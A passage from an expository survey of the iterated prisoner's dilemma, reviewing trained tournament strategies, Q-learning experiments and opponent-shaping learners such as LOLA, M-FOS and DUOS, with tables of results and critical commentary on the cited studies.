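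The third machine, TF3, has no handshake and cooperates with anyone who rarely defects. It was the only one of the three trained with noise, and it had eight states while the others had sixteen. Noise could plausibly have prevented a handshake from evolving, since one flipped move in the opening would make a copy look like a different strategy, but one training result for each setup is not enough to tell. The two machines with handshakes show that training a strategy to take over a population can produce one that cooperates with its own copies and almost nobody else.

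### Axelrod's advice reconsidered

Both studies used the library as a fixed field. Glynatsi and colleagues later varied the field, using the same design as Glynatsi and Knight's random tournaments. They drew 11,400 random fields from 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with each: a standard one, one with noise, one with an uncertain end and one with both. They excluded from the main analysis any tournament with more than 10 percent noise or more than a 10 percent chance of ending after each round.

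Ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard tournaments were the trained ones from 2017. No strategy led in all four types, but Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 ranked second or fourth in every one. Its counterpart trained without noise, Evolved FSM 16, came first with an uncertain end and second in the standard tournaments, but 14th with noise and outside the top 15 with both complications. Training with noise apparently cost a little in familiar conditions and made the strategy much more reliable in others. (The paper says that DBS won every noisy tournament it entered, but the figure behind this is a median rank of zero, which means only that it won at least half.)

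The researchers then looked for properties that high-ranking strategies had in common and compared them with Axelrod's advice.

| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | The same, when there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | The same, but retaliate more readily in short matches and be more generous with noise |
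| Don't be too clever | Being clever is fine |
| – | Match the average level of cooperation in the field |

The success of the trained strategies supports the revised advice on cleverness, and the advice on niceness also has reasonable support. In standard tournaments, strategies that nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, with a correlation of about 0.5.

The case for being a little envious is weaker. It relies partly on a measure of how closely a strategy resembles a zero-determinant strategy, which the paper treats as a sign of extortion. But TFT is a zero-determinant strategy, so it would count as fully extortionate by this measure even though it never outscores its opponent. The exploitation of weak opponents in the 2017 matches is better evidence.

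The last piece of advice, to match the average player's cooperation rate, may confuse cause and effect. Winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. But a reciprocating strategy will cooperate more in a cooperative field whether or not it was designed to match the average, so this pattern doesn't show that designing a strategy to do so would improve its results.

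### Every small program

People chose which strategies to write or train for all these tournaments. In *Games between Programs* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls it unscientific to judge TFT against whatever programs people happened to submit, and instead enumerates all programs of a given size. He starts with finite state machines, in which each state specifies a move and the opponent's move determines the next state. With two states, there are 22 machines that behave differently, including TFT and grim trigger.

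When all 22 machines play each other, grim trigger wins and TFT finishes well down the ranking. Grim trigger takes the lead only after 13 rounds, so the ranking depends on match length. It probably does well because forgiving many of the simple machines brings no benefit. For example, against a player that always alternates between cooperation and defection, grim trigger averages 3 points a round with Axelrod's payoffs and TFT averages 2.5. As in Kretz's complete sets of strategies, machines that hardly anyone would choose count as much as sensible ones. The result is good evidence that TFT's success depends on its opponents, but it doesn't show that grim trigger is a better choice against opponents that people design.

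Machines with more states do somewhat better against the 22 opponents, but each added state helps less. The best average payoff rises from −0.87 with two states to −0.80 with three and −0.77 with four (all payoffs on this scale are negative). A ten-state machine found by random mutation and selection reached −0.73.

Wolfram also asked whether winning takes complicated behaviour, using cellular automata, programs that repeatedly update a row of cells by a local rule. The opponent's past moves form the first row, and a cell in the last row gives the next move. The rules with the highest payoffs tended to behave simply. This was clearer in the prisoner's dilemma than in matching pennies, where one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. But for three-state machines playing matching pennies, he found no strong relation between payoff and complexity.

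### Fitted to a known field

A trained strategy's rank depends partly on having trained against the same opponents it faces in the tournament. Vincent and Fryer (2021), in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, started with a hand-written finite state machine that came 35th in the library's tournament. Fifty generations of training against the library brought it to fourth place, and another 500 brought it to first. The final version has six usable states and scored 2.878 points a round, against 2.876 for EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2. The same machine had scored 2.888 in another run, before they removed two states it could never reach, so a lead of 0.002 is well within the variation between runs. Anyone with the library and some computing time could probably train a strategy to first place in the same way.

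Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best parameters depend on the opponents. Most of their strategies were trained on an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several others, but they had trained against the great majority of their tournament opponents. The random fields of 2024 came from the same library, so they changed the mix of opponents without introducing many new ones. A stronger test would train strategies on half the library and rank them against the other half.

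Wolfram evolved a ten-state machine to play matching pennies. It beat every two-state machine, with an average payoff of 1, the maximum. It settled into different groups of states against different opponents, as if it had a separate strategy for each. Against all 956 three-state machines, which it hadn't trained on, its average payoff fell to 0.60. It still did well, but it lost to opponents for which it had no suitable group of states.

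The trained strategies also can't make up for such gaps during a tournament, because they no longer learn. The 2017 field included four simple learners, all variants of Q-learning, but the rules required every player to start afresh in each 200-round match. The tournament therefore couldn't test TFT or the trained strategies against an opponent with thousands of rounds in which to learn.

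## Experiments with simple reinforcement learners

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from rewards which actions to take. Most experiments with such learners in the IPD use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Given enough rounds, Q-learners learn to cooperate with TFT. Two Q-learners playing each other sometimes end up cooperating and sometimes defecting. Researchers disagree about whether the cooperation is reciprocity or a side effect of how the learners explore.

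### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish and a column for each move. The entry Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total discounted points it will earn if it makes move a in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. If it remembers only the last round, the situations are that round's four possible outcomes, so the table has eight entries. Choosing the move with the higher value in each row gives a memory-one strategy.

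After each round, the learner updates only the entry for the situation it was in and the move it made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [points earned + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience, and the discount factor δ is the weight on future points, like Axelrod's w. The last term lets the learner connect a defection with the retaliation one round later.

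The learner moves at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise makes the move with the higher value. Without random moves, it might never learn what the other move is worth. In many experiments ε starts near 1 and falls over time.

The next table shows a Q-learner playing five rounds against TFT, with Axelrod's payoffs, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. All Q-values start at 0, and the learner begins as if both players had just cooperated. Its defection in round 2 is random exploration.

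| Round | Last outcome | Learner | TFT | Points | Updated entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | C | C | 3 | Q(CC, C) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| 2 | CC | D | C | 5 | Q(CC, D) = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| 3 | DC | D | D | 1 | Q(DC, D) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 4 | DD | C | D | 0 | Q(DD, C) = 0 |
| 5 | CD | C | C | 3 | Q(CD, C) = 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 2.625 |

At this point, defecting after mutual cooperation looks better, by 2.5 to 1.5. The learner has experienced TFT's retaliation, but the cost hasn't yet reached the entry for the defection that caused it. That takes many more visits to each situation. If the learner keeps trying both moves everywhere, the entries settle at these values:

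| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| TFT is about to cooperate (after CC or CD) | 30 | 29.3 |
| TFT is about to defect (after DC or DD) | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperation has a higher value than defection in every row, but after mutual cooperation the difference is only 0.7 points out of 30, so a small error in the estimates can reverse the order. A Q-learner trained against TFT also learns to cooperate unconditionally rather than to play TFT, because a player facing TFT never gains by retaliating.

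### Learning against TFT and against another learner

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a variety of Q-learners against TFT and against each other. All learned to play optimally against TFT but had difficulty with other learners. Sandholm and Crites give two reasons. The other learner keeps changing, so the values a learner is trying to estimate change too. And unlike TFT, the other learner doesn't start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation.

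The way Q-learners explore makes the second problem worse. When two learners both start with a high exploration rate, each faces an opponent that moves almost at random. Defecting earns more against such an opponent, so both learn to defect first. DOWNING similarly opened with defection because it assumed its opponent was unresponsive.

Exploration also affects what a learner can learn from playing TFT, which copies each random defection one round later. If the learner cooperates in that round, it scores 0. A learner with one-round memory can tell that the 0 followed its own defection, but a learner without memory keeps only one value estimate for cooperation, and every such 0 lowers it. If one in ten of its moves is a random defection, its cooperative moves earn an average of 2.7 points in the same round and its defections earn 4.6. When both players reciprocate while exploring, they echo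 each other's random defections, as two TFT players do with noise, so mutual reciprocity looks much less valuable than it would be without exploration.

Sandholm and Crites varied how many past rounds the learners could use, whether they stored values in a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. Longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration worked best, though longer exploration can be very slow. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained two table-based Q-learners with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and different rates of exploration decay, and says an agent would learn to cooperate only after "many lifetimes in prison".

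### Q-learners among Axelrod-style strategies

TFT is an easy opponent to learn from because its next move depends only on the learner's last one. Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, trained learners against TFT and four other strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. Their Q-learners used a neural network instead of a lookup table and took the last four rounds as input. The table gives average scores over 100 rounds. Hyper-Q is a variant that also predicts the opponent's next move, and LTP is Anastassacos and Musolesi's own method.

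| Learner | TFT | Punisher | Forgetful Grudger | Prober | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 300 | 300 | 300 | 166.7 | 391.6 |
| Hyper-Q | 300 | 300 | 300 | 305 | 400 |
| LTP | 300 | 300 | 300 | 154.5 | 384.9 |

The first three opponents start by cooperating and punish defection, and every learner scored the 300 points that steady cooperation earns against them. Sneaky defects if the opponent has cooperated three times in a row or has defected more often than it has cooperated. An unconditional cooperator would earn 9 points in the first three rounds and nothing afterwards. Alternating between cooperation and defection avoids both conditions and earns 400 points, the score Hyper-Q reached. The learners cooperated only where doing so raised their scores, so their cooperation with TFT doesn't reflect a general tendency to cooperate.

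When two Q-learners played each other, they learned to defect every time. Hyper-Q learners learned this faster, because a learner that correctly predicts more defection has more reason to defect.

Anastassacos and Musolesi then added TFT players to the two Q-learners and paired everyone at random for 20-round matches. With one TFT player, the learners scored much better, and with two, they also consistently cooperated with each other. Even with one TFT player, a learner scores more by reciprocating than by always defecting. If the other learner always defects, playing TFT averages (60 + 19)/2 = 39.5 points a match, and always defecting averages (24 + 20)/2 = 22. The second TFT player probably helped because the learners met consistent retaliation more often while they were still exploring. Adding Punisher, which also retaliates immediately, didn't produce cooperation.

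Learning through probing (LTP) changes the learner instead of its surroundings. Before the main training, a separate component, the probe, plays the opponent and records how the opponent's behaviour changes over five learning updates. The learner then trains on rewards that include those later results, with each further update discounted by a factor η. Two LTP learners consistently cooperated when η was 0.99 and defected like ordinary Q-learners when it was 0.5 or below, with the change at about 0.7. This suggests that the ordinary learners defected because they ignored how their moves would change their opponent's behaviour.

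### Which strategies Q-learners end up with

Other researchers have found that ordinary Q-learners can cooperate without help from TFT players. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) estimated which strategies these learners use to cooperate, applying a method economists developed for human players. The method assumes that each player follows one of 25 candidate strategies, apart from occasional mistakes, and finds the mix of strategies that makes the recorded moves most likely. Trained learners make no mistakes, and when both players always cooperate, TFT looks the same as always-cooperate. The researchers therefore forced one player to deviate in three rounds and recorded how the other responded. For learners with one-round memory, they could check the estimates against the learners' value tables, and they found only minor differences.

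In a revised version of the study, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 pairs of learners in each of twelve games. T, P and S were 50, 25 and 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. Axelrod's R lies halfway between P and T, so his game falls between those with R at 32 and 40. Exploration faded out during training, which normally continued until neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds. The table shows how often learners with one-round memory cooperated after training.

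| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.4% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 39% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 55% | 60% |

Cooperation generally increased with the reward and the discount factor. Memory length had no consistent effect. With R = 40 and δ = 0.9, for example, cooperation rates were 39, 42 and 21 percent for memories of one, two and three rounds. Human players in laboratory experiments cooperated more than these learners in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight.

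The learners in the table made only about 20 random trials of each entry. With 1,000 such trials, cooperation at δ = 0.95 fell from 38 to about 8 percent with R = 32 but rose from 55 to about 85 percent with R = 40. Much of the cooperation with R = 32 therefore seems to have come from learners that hadn't explored enough to find out that defection earned more.

TFT was never the main way of cooperating in these games. In the four games with the highest rewards and discount factors, between 5 and 15 percent of one-round learners used it. With more exploration, the most common strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move. Many other learners used win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is why cooperation fell slightly when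 δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 with R = 48.

Whether win-stay, lose-shift deters defection helps explain the effect of exploration. Against this strategy, a single defection gains T − R immediately and loses R − P in the next round, after which both players cooperate again. With discount factor δ, the strategy deters defection only if δ(R − P) is at least T − R. With R = 32, the gain is 18 and the later loss only 7, so it can't deter defection at any discount factor. It is therefore not an equilibrium in this game, although Kasberger and colleagues call it one. With R = 40, the gain is 10 and the loss 15, so it deters defection if δ is at least 2/3. With Axelrod's payoffs, the gain and loss are both 2, so any discounting makes defection worthwhile.

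### Cooperation in learners that cannot reciprocate

Even learners with no memory of past rounds can cooperate much of the time, although they cannot punish a particular defection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza attribute this cooperation to a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling.

Suppose two memoryless learners count only the points from the current round and are both cooperating. With Axelrod's payoffs, each estimates that cooperation is worth about 3 points. When one tries defecting, it earns 5, so it starts to defect regularly. The other then earns nothing by cooperating and soon defects too. Both now earn 1 point a round, so their estimates for defection fall, but they cooperate too rarely to update their old estimates for cooperation. Once defection's estimate drops below cooperation's outdated one, both return to cooperating and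 the cycle repeats.

This works only because a Q-learner updates its estimate for a rarely used move more slowly. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that update all moves at the same speed avoid these cycles and stop playing dominated moves, such as cooperation in the one-round game. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) studies similar memoryless learners with Axelrod's payoffs and also finds oscillations and temporary cooperation. For learners like these, apparent cooperation is a by-product of how they explore and update.

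### How learners with memory can leave mutual defection

Learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate and to punish defection. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that this can happen even if both players start by always defecting. The proof is for self-play in which both players share one value table.

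The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.9 is an example without exploration. Mutual defection forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250 points, and mutual cooperation forever 400. Alternating between the two is worth about 321 if the next round is mutual defection.

1. Both players defect every round, so only Q(DD, D) changes, and it approaches 250. If Q(DD, C) started between 250 and 321, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both players cooperate after mutual defection.
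2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. This is win-shift, lose-shift. Q(CC, D) approaches 321. If Q(CC, C) started between 321 and 400, it eventually becomes the higher value.
3. Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which gives win-stay, lose-shift. Q(CC, C) rises towards 400, so they keep cooperating.

The players need to start with optimistic estimates of cooperation, as the revised version of DOWNING did. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with a little exploration and small learning steps, the learners leave permanent defection with high probability. However, the theorem counts win-shift, lose-shift as cooperative, and two players using it cooperate only half the time. In simulations with optimistic starting values, no runs reached cooperation when the exploration rate was 0.2.

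The shared table matters because it makes both players switch at the same time. With separate tables, the first player to try cooperating earns S and may go back to defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. Optimistic starting values may also matter less outside the proof, since Kasberger and colleagues found much the same strategies with several other sets.

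TFT can't be the end point of this kind of learning, because a Q-learner facing TFT does better to forgive. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds the same problem in a population of learners that adjust their strategies in small steps. The paper gives a condition under which all players move to TFT when they are allowed almost no forgiveness. Without that restriction, each player gains by forgiving more once the others reciprocate strongly enough, so the population turns away from TFT before reaching it.

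### Learners that never stop exploring

Some economists argue that Q-learners cooperate only because their exploration rate fades to zero. If learners stop experimenting while they are cooperating, they never find out whether defection would score higher. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, tested this by keeping the exploration rate constant. Each learner had its own table and remembered only the previous round. The learners never settled on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time spent in each.

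To predict which strategy would be more common, they looked for the situation in which the values of cooperating and defecting are closest. The smaller this gap, the more easily random fluctuations can reverse the order and change the strategy. The smallest gap is larger for win-stay, lose-shift than for always-defect when the discount factor exceeds

2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

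If T = 5, R = 4, P = 0.5 and S = 0, this threshold is about 0.54 with an exploration rate of 10 percent and 0.71 with 20 percent. Constant exploration therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of settings for 200 million rounds each. The formula predicted well whether cooperation or defection would dominate. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where a perfect score is 1 and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

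With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is 1.5 even when exploration is close to zero. No discount factor is that high, so the formula predicts that defection will dominate. It predicts the same for Kasberger and colleagues' game with R = 40, but learners in that game that explored thoroughly and then stopped exploring cooperated 85 percent of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the critics are partly right and that some of this cooperation depends on exploration ending.

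*Kant-Q* (2026) gets learners to cooperate under Axelrod's payoffs by rewarding each one with the average of both players' points instead of its own. This removes the dilemma, because cooperating then earns a learner 3 points instead of 2.5 against a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

### Would the cooperation survive a different opponent?

Whether Q-learners have found reciprocity depends on which learners one means. Memoryless learners haven't. Learners that settle on win-stay, lose-shift do punish defection, and they do so most often where the punishment is strong enough to deter it. But their strategies fit the partner they trained with, as Kasberger and colleagues found when they trained learners in groups of ten with changing partners. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger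 became the main cooperative strategy. (Training also took longer in these groups, which may account for part of the difference.)

The strategies that learners reach with a fixed partner are also easier to exploit than TFT. The table gives long-run averages with Axelrod's payoffs, assuming the strategies no longer change.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against always-defect | Always-defect's score |
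|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Always-defect gains as much against win-stay, lose-shift as against win-shift, lose-shift, because both opponents cooperate after mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues, however, single out win-shift, lose-shift as easy to exploit.

A Q-learner that is still learning can protect itself against always-defect, because its estimate of the value of cooperating falls each time it cooperates and the opponent defects. It has no such protection against one of Press and Dyson's extortioners, because a learner that reliably finds the best reply to a fixed strategy will learn to cooperate with the extortioner and receive the smaller share.

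## Learners that steer how their opponent learns

An extortioner profits from a learner because the learner adapts to its opponent. A player that expects its opponent to adapt can choose its own moves or updates to influence what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The learners in this research usually adjust the probabilities of a memory-one strategy directly, instead of estimating the value of each move as Q-learners do.

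### Why two naive learners usually defect

The simplest such learner uses gradient ascent. After each match, it works out how its expected score would change if it raised each of its probabilities slightly, and moves each one a small step in the direction that raises the score. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' strategies and V₁ for the first player's expected score, the update is

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

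where δ is the step size and ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per probability. The calculation holds θ₂ fixed, which makes this a naive learner.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) paired two of these learners in 50 training runs, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S and a discount factor of 0.96. The learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly the −2 that each gets from mutual defection.

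A simplified match shows why. Suppose Ann cooperates with probability p after Bob cooperates and q after he defects, while Bob cooperates with the same probability y in every round. With these payoffs, each player gets −2 points a round, plus 2 if the other cooperates and minus 1 for cooperating. Ann cooperates in q + (p − q)y of rounds, so the long-run averages are

Ann: −2 + 2y − [q + (p − q)y]

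Bob: −2 + 2[q + (p − q)y] − y

Bob's slope is 2(p − q) − 1, so he learns to cooperate more only if p exceeds q by more than 1/2. If Ann's p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of that is one in eight. Ann's slopes are −y for p and −(1 − y) for q, so she lowers both. Her calculation treats y as fixed, and if y is fixed, rewarding Bob's cooperation only loses her points. Even if she starts with TFT, p keeps falling as long as Bob sometimes cooperates, and once p is below 1/2, he learns to defect too.

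### LOLA: anticipating the opponent's next update

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), tries to maximise its score after the opponent has taken one naive step. That step is Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the opponent's step size. If the step is small, LOLA's score afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The opponent's step depends on θ₁, because the first player's strategy determines which changes are profitable for the second. LOLA therefore differentiates through the step, holding the last factor constant, and its update becomes

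new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

The first factor in the extra term is how much LOLA would gain from a change in the opponent's strategy. The second is how much LOLA can influence the direction of that change.

In the example, let p, q and y all start at 1/2. The naive slopes for Ann are then −1/2 for both p and q. Raising p or lowering q increases Bob's step at a rate of 2η, and Ann gains 2 points for each unit increase in y, so the extra term is +4η for p and −4η for q. If η is above 1/8, Ann raises p and lowers q, which takes her towards TFT's (1, 0). If η is smaller, she starts by lowering both, as a naive learner would.

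Two LOLA agents in the full game averaged −1.06 points a round, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. In most runs, both learned to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other's previous move. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of TFT play at 81 percent. Their measure seems loose, because it gives 21 percent to the naive learners, which almost always defected. The average scores are therefore better evidence. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled matches, their average fell only to −1.17.

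Nobody had programmed LOLA to reciprocate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, reports that the researchers had not expected it to. The search was small, though, because each strategy consisted of five probabilities, and TFT sets each of them to 0 or 1.

Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round robin with four older learning algorithms, two of them Q-learners, with 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds per pairing. LOLA had the highest average score in the IPD. No fixed strategy took part, so the result doesn't show whether LOLA does better than TFT, the strategy it usually learns.

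Switching to LOLA raises a naive learner's score from −1.99 to −1.28 against another naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against LOLA. Foerster and colleagues then tested an agent that differentiates through LOLA's update. It scored −1.17 against LOLA, lower than the −1.04 that a second LOLA agent scores, and they took this as a sign that LOLA is hard to exploit.

LOLA uses the opponent's exact strategy and payoffs, and it assumes that the opponent learns naively, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves. They used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player two points. Agents that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. With estimated parameters,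 this fell to about 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for collecting coins regardless of colour.

### M-FOS: choosing a strategy for each episode

LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game of its own. Each move in this higher-level game is a complete memory-one strategy for the next episode of the IPD. The M-FOS agent sees the strategies both players used in the last episode and picks its next one. Its reward is its score in the new episode, after which the opponent updates. The higher-level game ends after 100 such moves.

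M-FOS learns this game by trial and error, so it doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule or differentiate through it. It may give up points in early episodes if the opponent's later behaviour makes up for them. The table gives the average score per round of the algorithm in each row against the one in each column.

| | Naive learner | M-MAML | LOLA | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.28 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
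| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.17 | −1.15 | −1.86 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.04 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

M-FOS scored better than mutual cooperation against every algorithm except itself. The naive learner scored −2.14 against M-FOS, which is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, so M-FOS took more from it than a fixed extortioner could. M-FOS played TFT until the learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The learner's updates were too small to keep up. This method fails against an opponent that sees each new strategy in advance and plays the best reply. Against that opponent, M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71.

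M-MAML is the most instructive opponent for judging TFT. It updates naively, but from a starting strategy that Lu and colleagues optimised in advance and that turned out close to TFT. It did well from that start against naive learners and LOLA, but scored −1.86 against M-FOS. Because M-MAML updated in response to M-FOS's latest strategy, M-FOS could steer it away from its starting strategy. M-FOS couldn't steer a fixed TFT player, and would do best to cooperate with it.

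For each pairing, the table shows the better result from two training methods. Whether M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA depended on the method. It did when trained with a genetic algorithm, but with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it only reached −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation. Against the naive learner, PPO did better than the genetic algorithm, scoring −0.51 compared with −0.75.

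Getting two M-FOS agents to cooperate also took a staged training schedule. Lu and colleagues warn that independent learning in the higher-level game is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point, so they first trained each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The two agents ended up playing mostly TFT.

Starting conditions mattered even more in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 100 points. After a single update from a random start, LOLA usually goes straight to force the opponent to swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, both did this, and they averaged −85.96. M-FOS lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87, when it had to begin with a random strategy, because LOLA was the first to commit to going straight. When M-FOS could also choose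 its opening strategy, it won, 0.5 to −1.5.

### A fixed strategy optimised against learners

M-FOS changes its strategy after every episode, but a strategy that never changes can also shape a learner. In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), Balaguer, Köster and colleagues searched for the fixed memory-one strategy that earns the most while its opponent learns. In the inner loop, a naive learner starts from a random strategy and takes 50 gradient steps against the fixed one. The outer loop then adjusts the fixed strategy to raise its total score over all 50 steps, and a new learner starts. They repeated this 10,000 times.

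They compared the optimised strategy with fixed TFT, win-stay, lose-shift, always-cooperate, always-defect, random play and a LOLA agent, all facing the same kind of learner. The optimised strategy matched the best alternative in eleven of twelve symmetric two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it clearly beat them all, including LOLA. A fixed strategy can therefore do very well against a naive learner, but TFT isn't the best one.

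Ann can eventually score higher against Bob than she does with TFT. Bob learns to cooperate against any strategy with p − q above 1/2. Once he has learned, Ann averages −1 with TFT. If she plays (0.6, 0) instead, she averages −0.6 and he averages −1.8. But Bob learns five times more slowly against (0.6, 0), because his slope is 0.2 instead of 1. A strategy optimised over 50 steps therefore has to balance Ann's payoff once Bob cooperates against the time he takes to learn. Such a strategy may also do badly against a copy of itself. Two players who both use (0.6, 0) soon defect in every round, whereas two TFT players cooperate.

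Balaguer and colleagues reported testing their prisoner's dilemma strategy only against learners that follow their own gradient, which are the opponents it was built for.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) describes the Good Shepherd as a simplified M-FOS without memory of how the opponent has been learning. The paper points out that an opponent can learn the best reply to such a player. In rock-paper-scissors, this forces the Good Shepherd to play all three moves equally often. It matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. In the paper's experiments, the Good Shepherd reached extortion-like play in that game, as did M-FOS and the paper's own method, SHAPER.

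They also tested a grid-world version of the dilemma, in which cooperating takes a whole sequence of moves. Two naive learners got 5.56 points each. Against a naive learner, the Good Shepherd got 16.16 and the learner got 24.35. The Good Shepherd's fixed policy still led the learner to a far better outcome for both sides, much as TFT is meant to, but it no longer got the larger share. SHAPER, a single network that remembers earlier episodes, got 22.44 to its opponent's 21.49.

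### DUOS: a learned update rule

People wrote the update rules of naive learners and LOLA by hand. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a computer search for one through meta-learning. The result, DUOS, consists of two networks. A small one holds the current memory-one strategy, and the other, the update rule, changes that strategy after every 20-round match.

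The rule receives DUOS's payoffs and, for each of the five situations (the opening and the four outcomes of a round), the share of rounds spent there, how often the opponent cooperated, DUOS's probability of cooperating and its average reward. It then raises or lowers DUOS's probability of cooperating in each situation. It has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. DUOS starts every series of matches with a random strategy, so whatever it learns about an opponent comes from the rule.

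The training objective was DUOS's average score over series of up to 100 matches. The opponents came in two stages:

| Opponent | First stage | Exploiter stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of DUOS | 40% | 30% |
| Naive learners | 40% | 25% |
| Always-cooperate | 10% | – |
| Always-defect | 10% | – |
| Trained exploiters | – | 30% |
| Varied strategies, including TFT | – | 15% |

In the exploiter stage, Lee and colleagues froze the rule, trained a network to score as highly as possible against it, added that network to the pool and resumed training. They did this six times. Each exploiter could read DUOS's current strategy before choosing its own. The varied strategies were TFT, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, always-cooperate, always-defect and a player that follows a random strategy for a few matches before it starts to learn. TFT made up about 2.5 percent of this stage.

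When DUOS played a copy of itself in training, each copy received the average of the two scores. As in Kant-Q, this removes the dilemma, so DUOS's cooperation with its copies results partly from the training objective.

### The DUOS tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in a round robin with Axelrod's payoffs. Each pair of trained agents played 128 series of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match, and both sides could adapt between matches. SHAPER and COALA-PG are networks that act on their own memory of play. POLA refines LOLA, and "OM" marks versions that estimate the opponent's strategy from its moves. M-FOS-H takes the moves of the last match as input instead of the opponent's strategy, and Reciprocator gets extra reward for answering the opponent's influence in kind.

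| Entrant | What it uses about the opponent | Average score | Average without the naive learner | Score against DUOS | DUOS's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Moves | 2.18 | 1.93 | – | – |
| LOLA-OM | Moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 1.96 | 1.83 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| SHAPER | Moves | 1.94 | 1.72 | 2.13 | 1.93 |
| M-FOS | Exact strategy | 1.91 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| POLA-OM | Moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
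| M-FOS-H | Moves | 1.73 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 1.83 |
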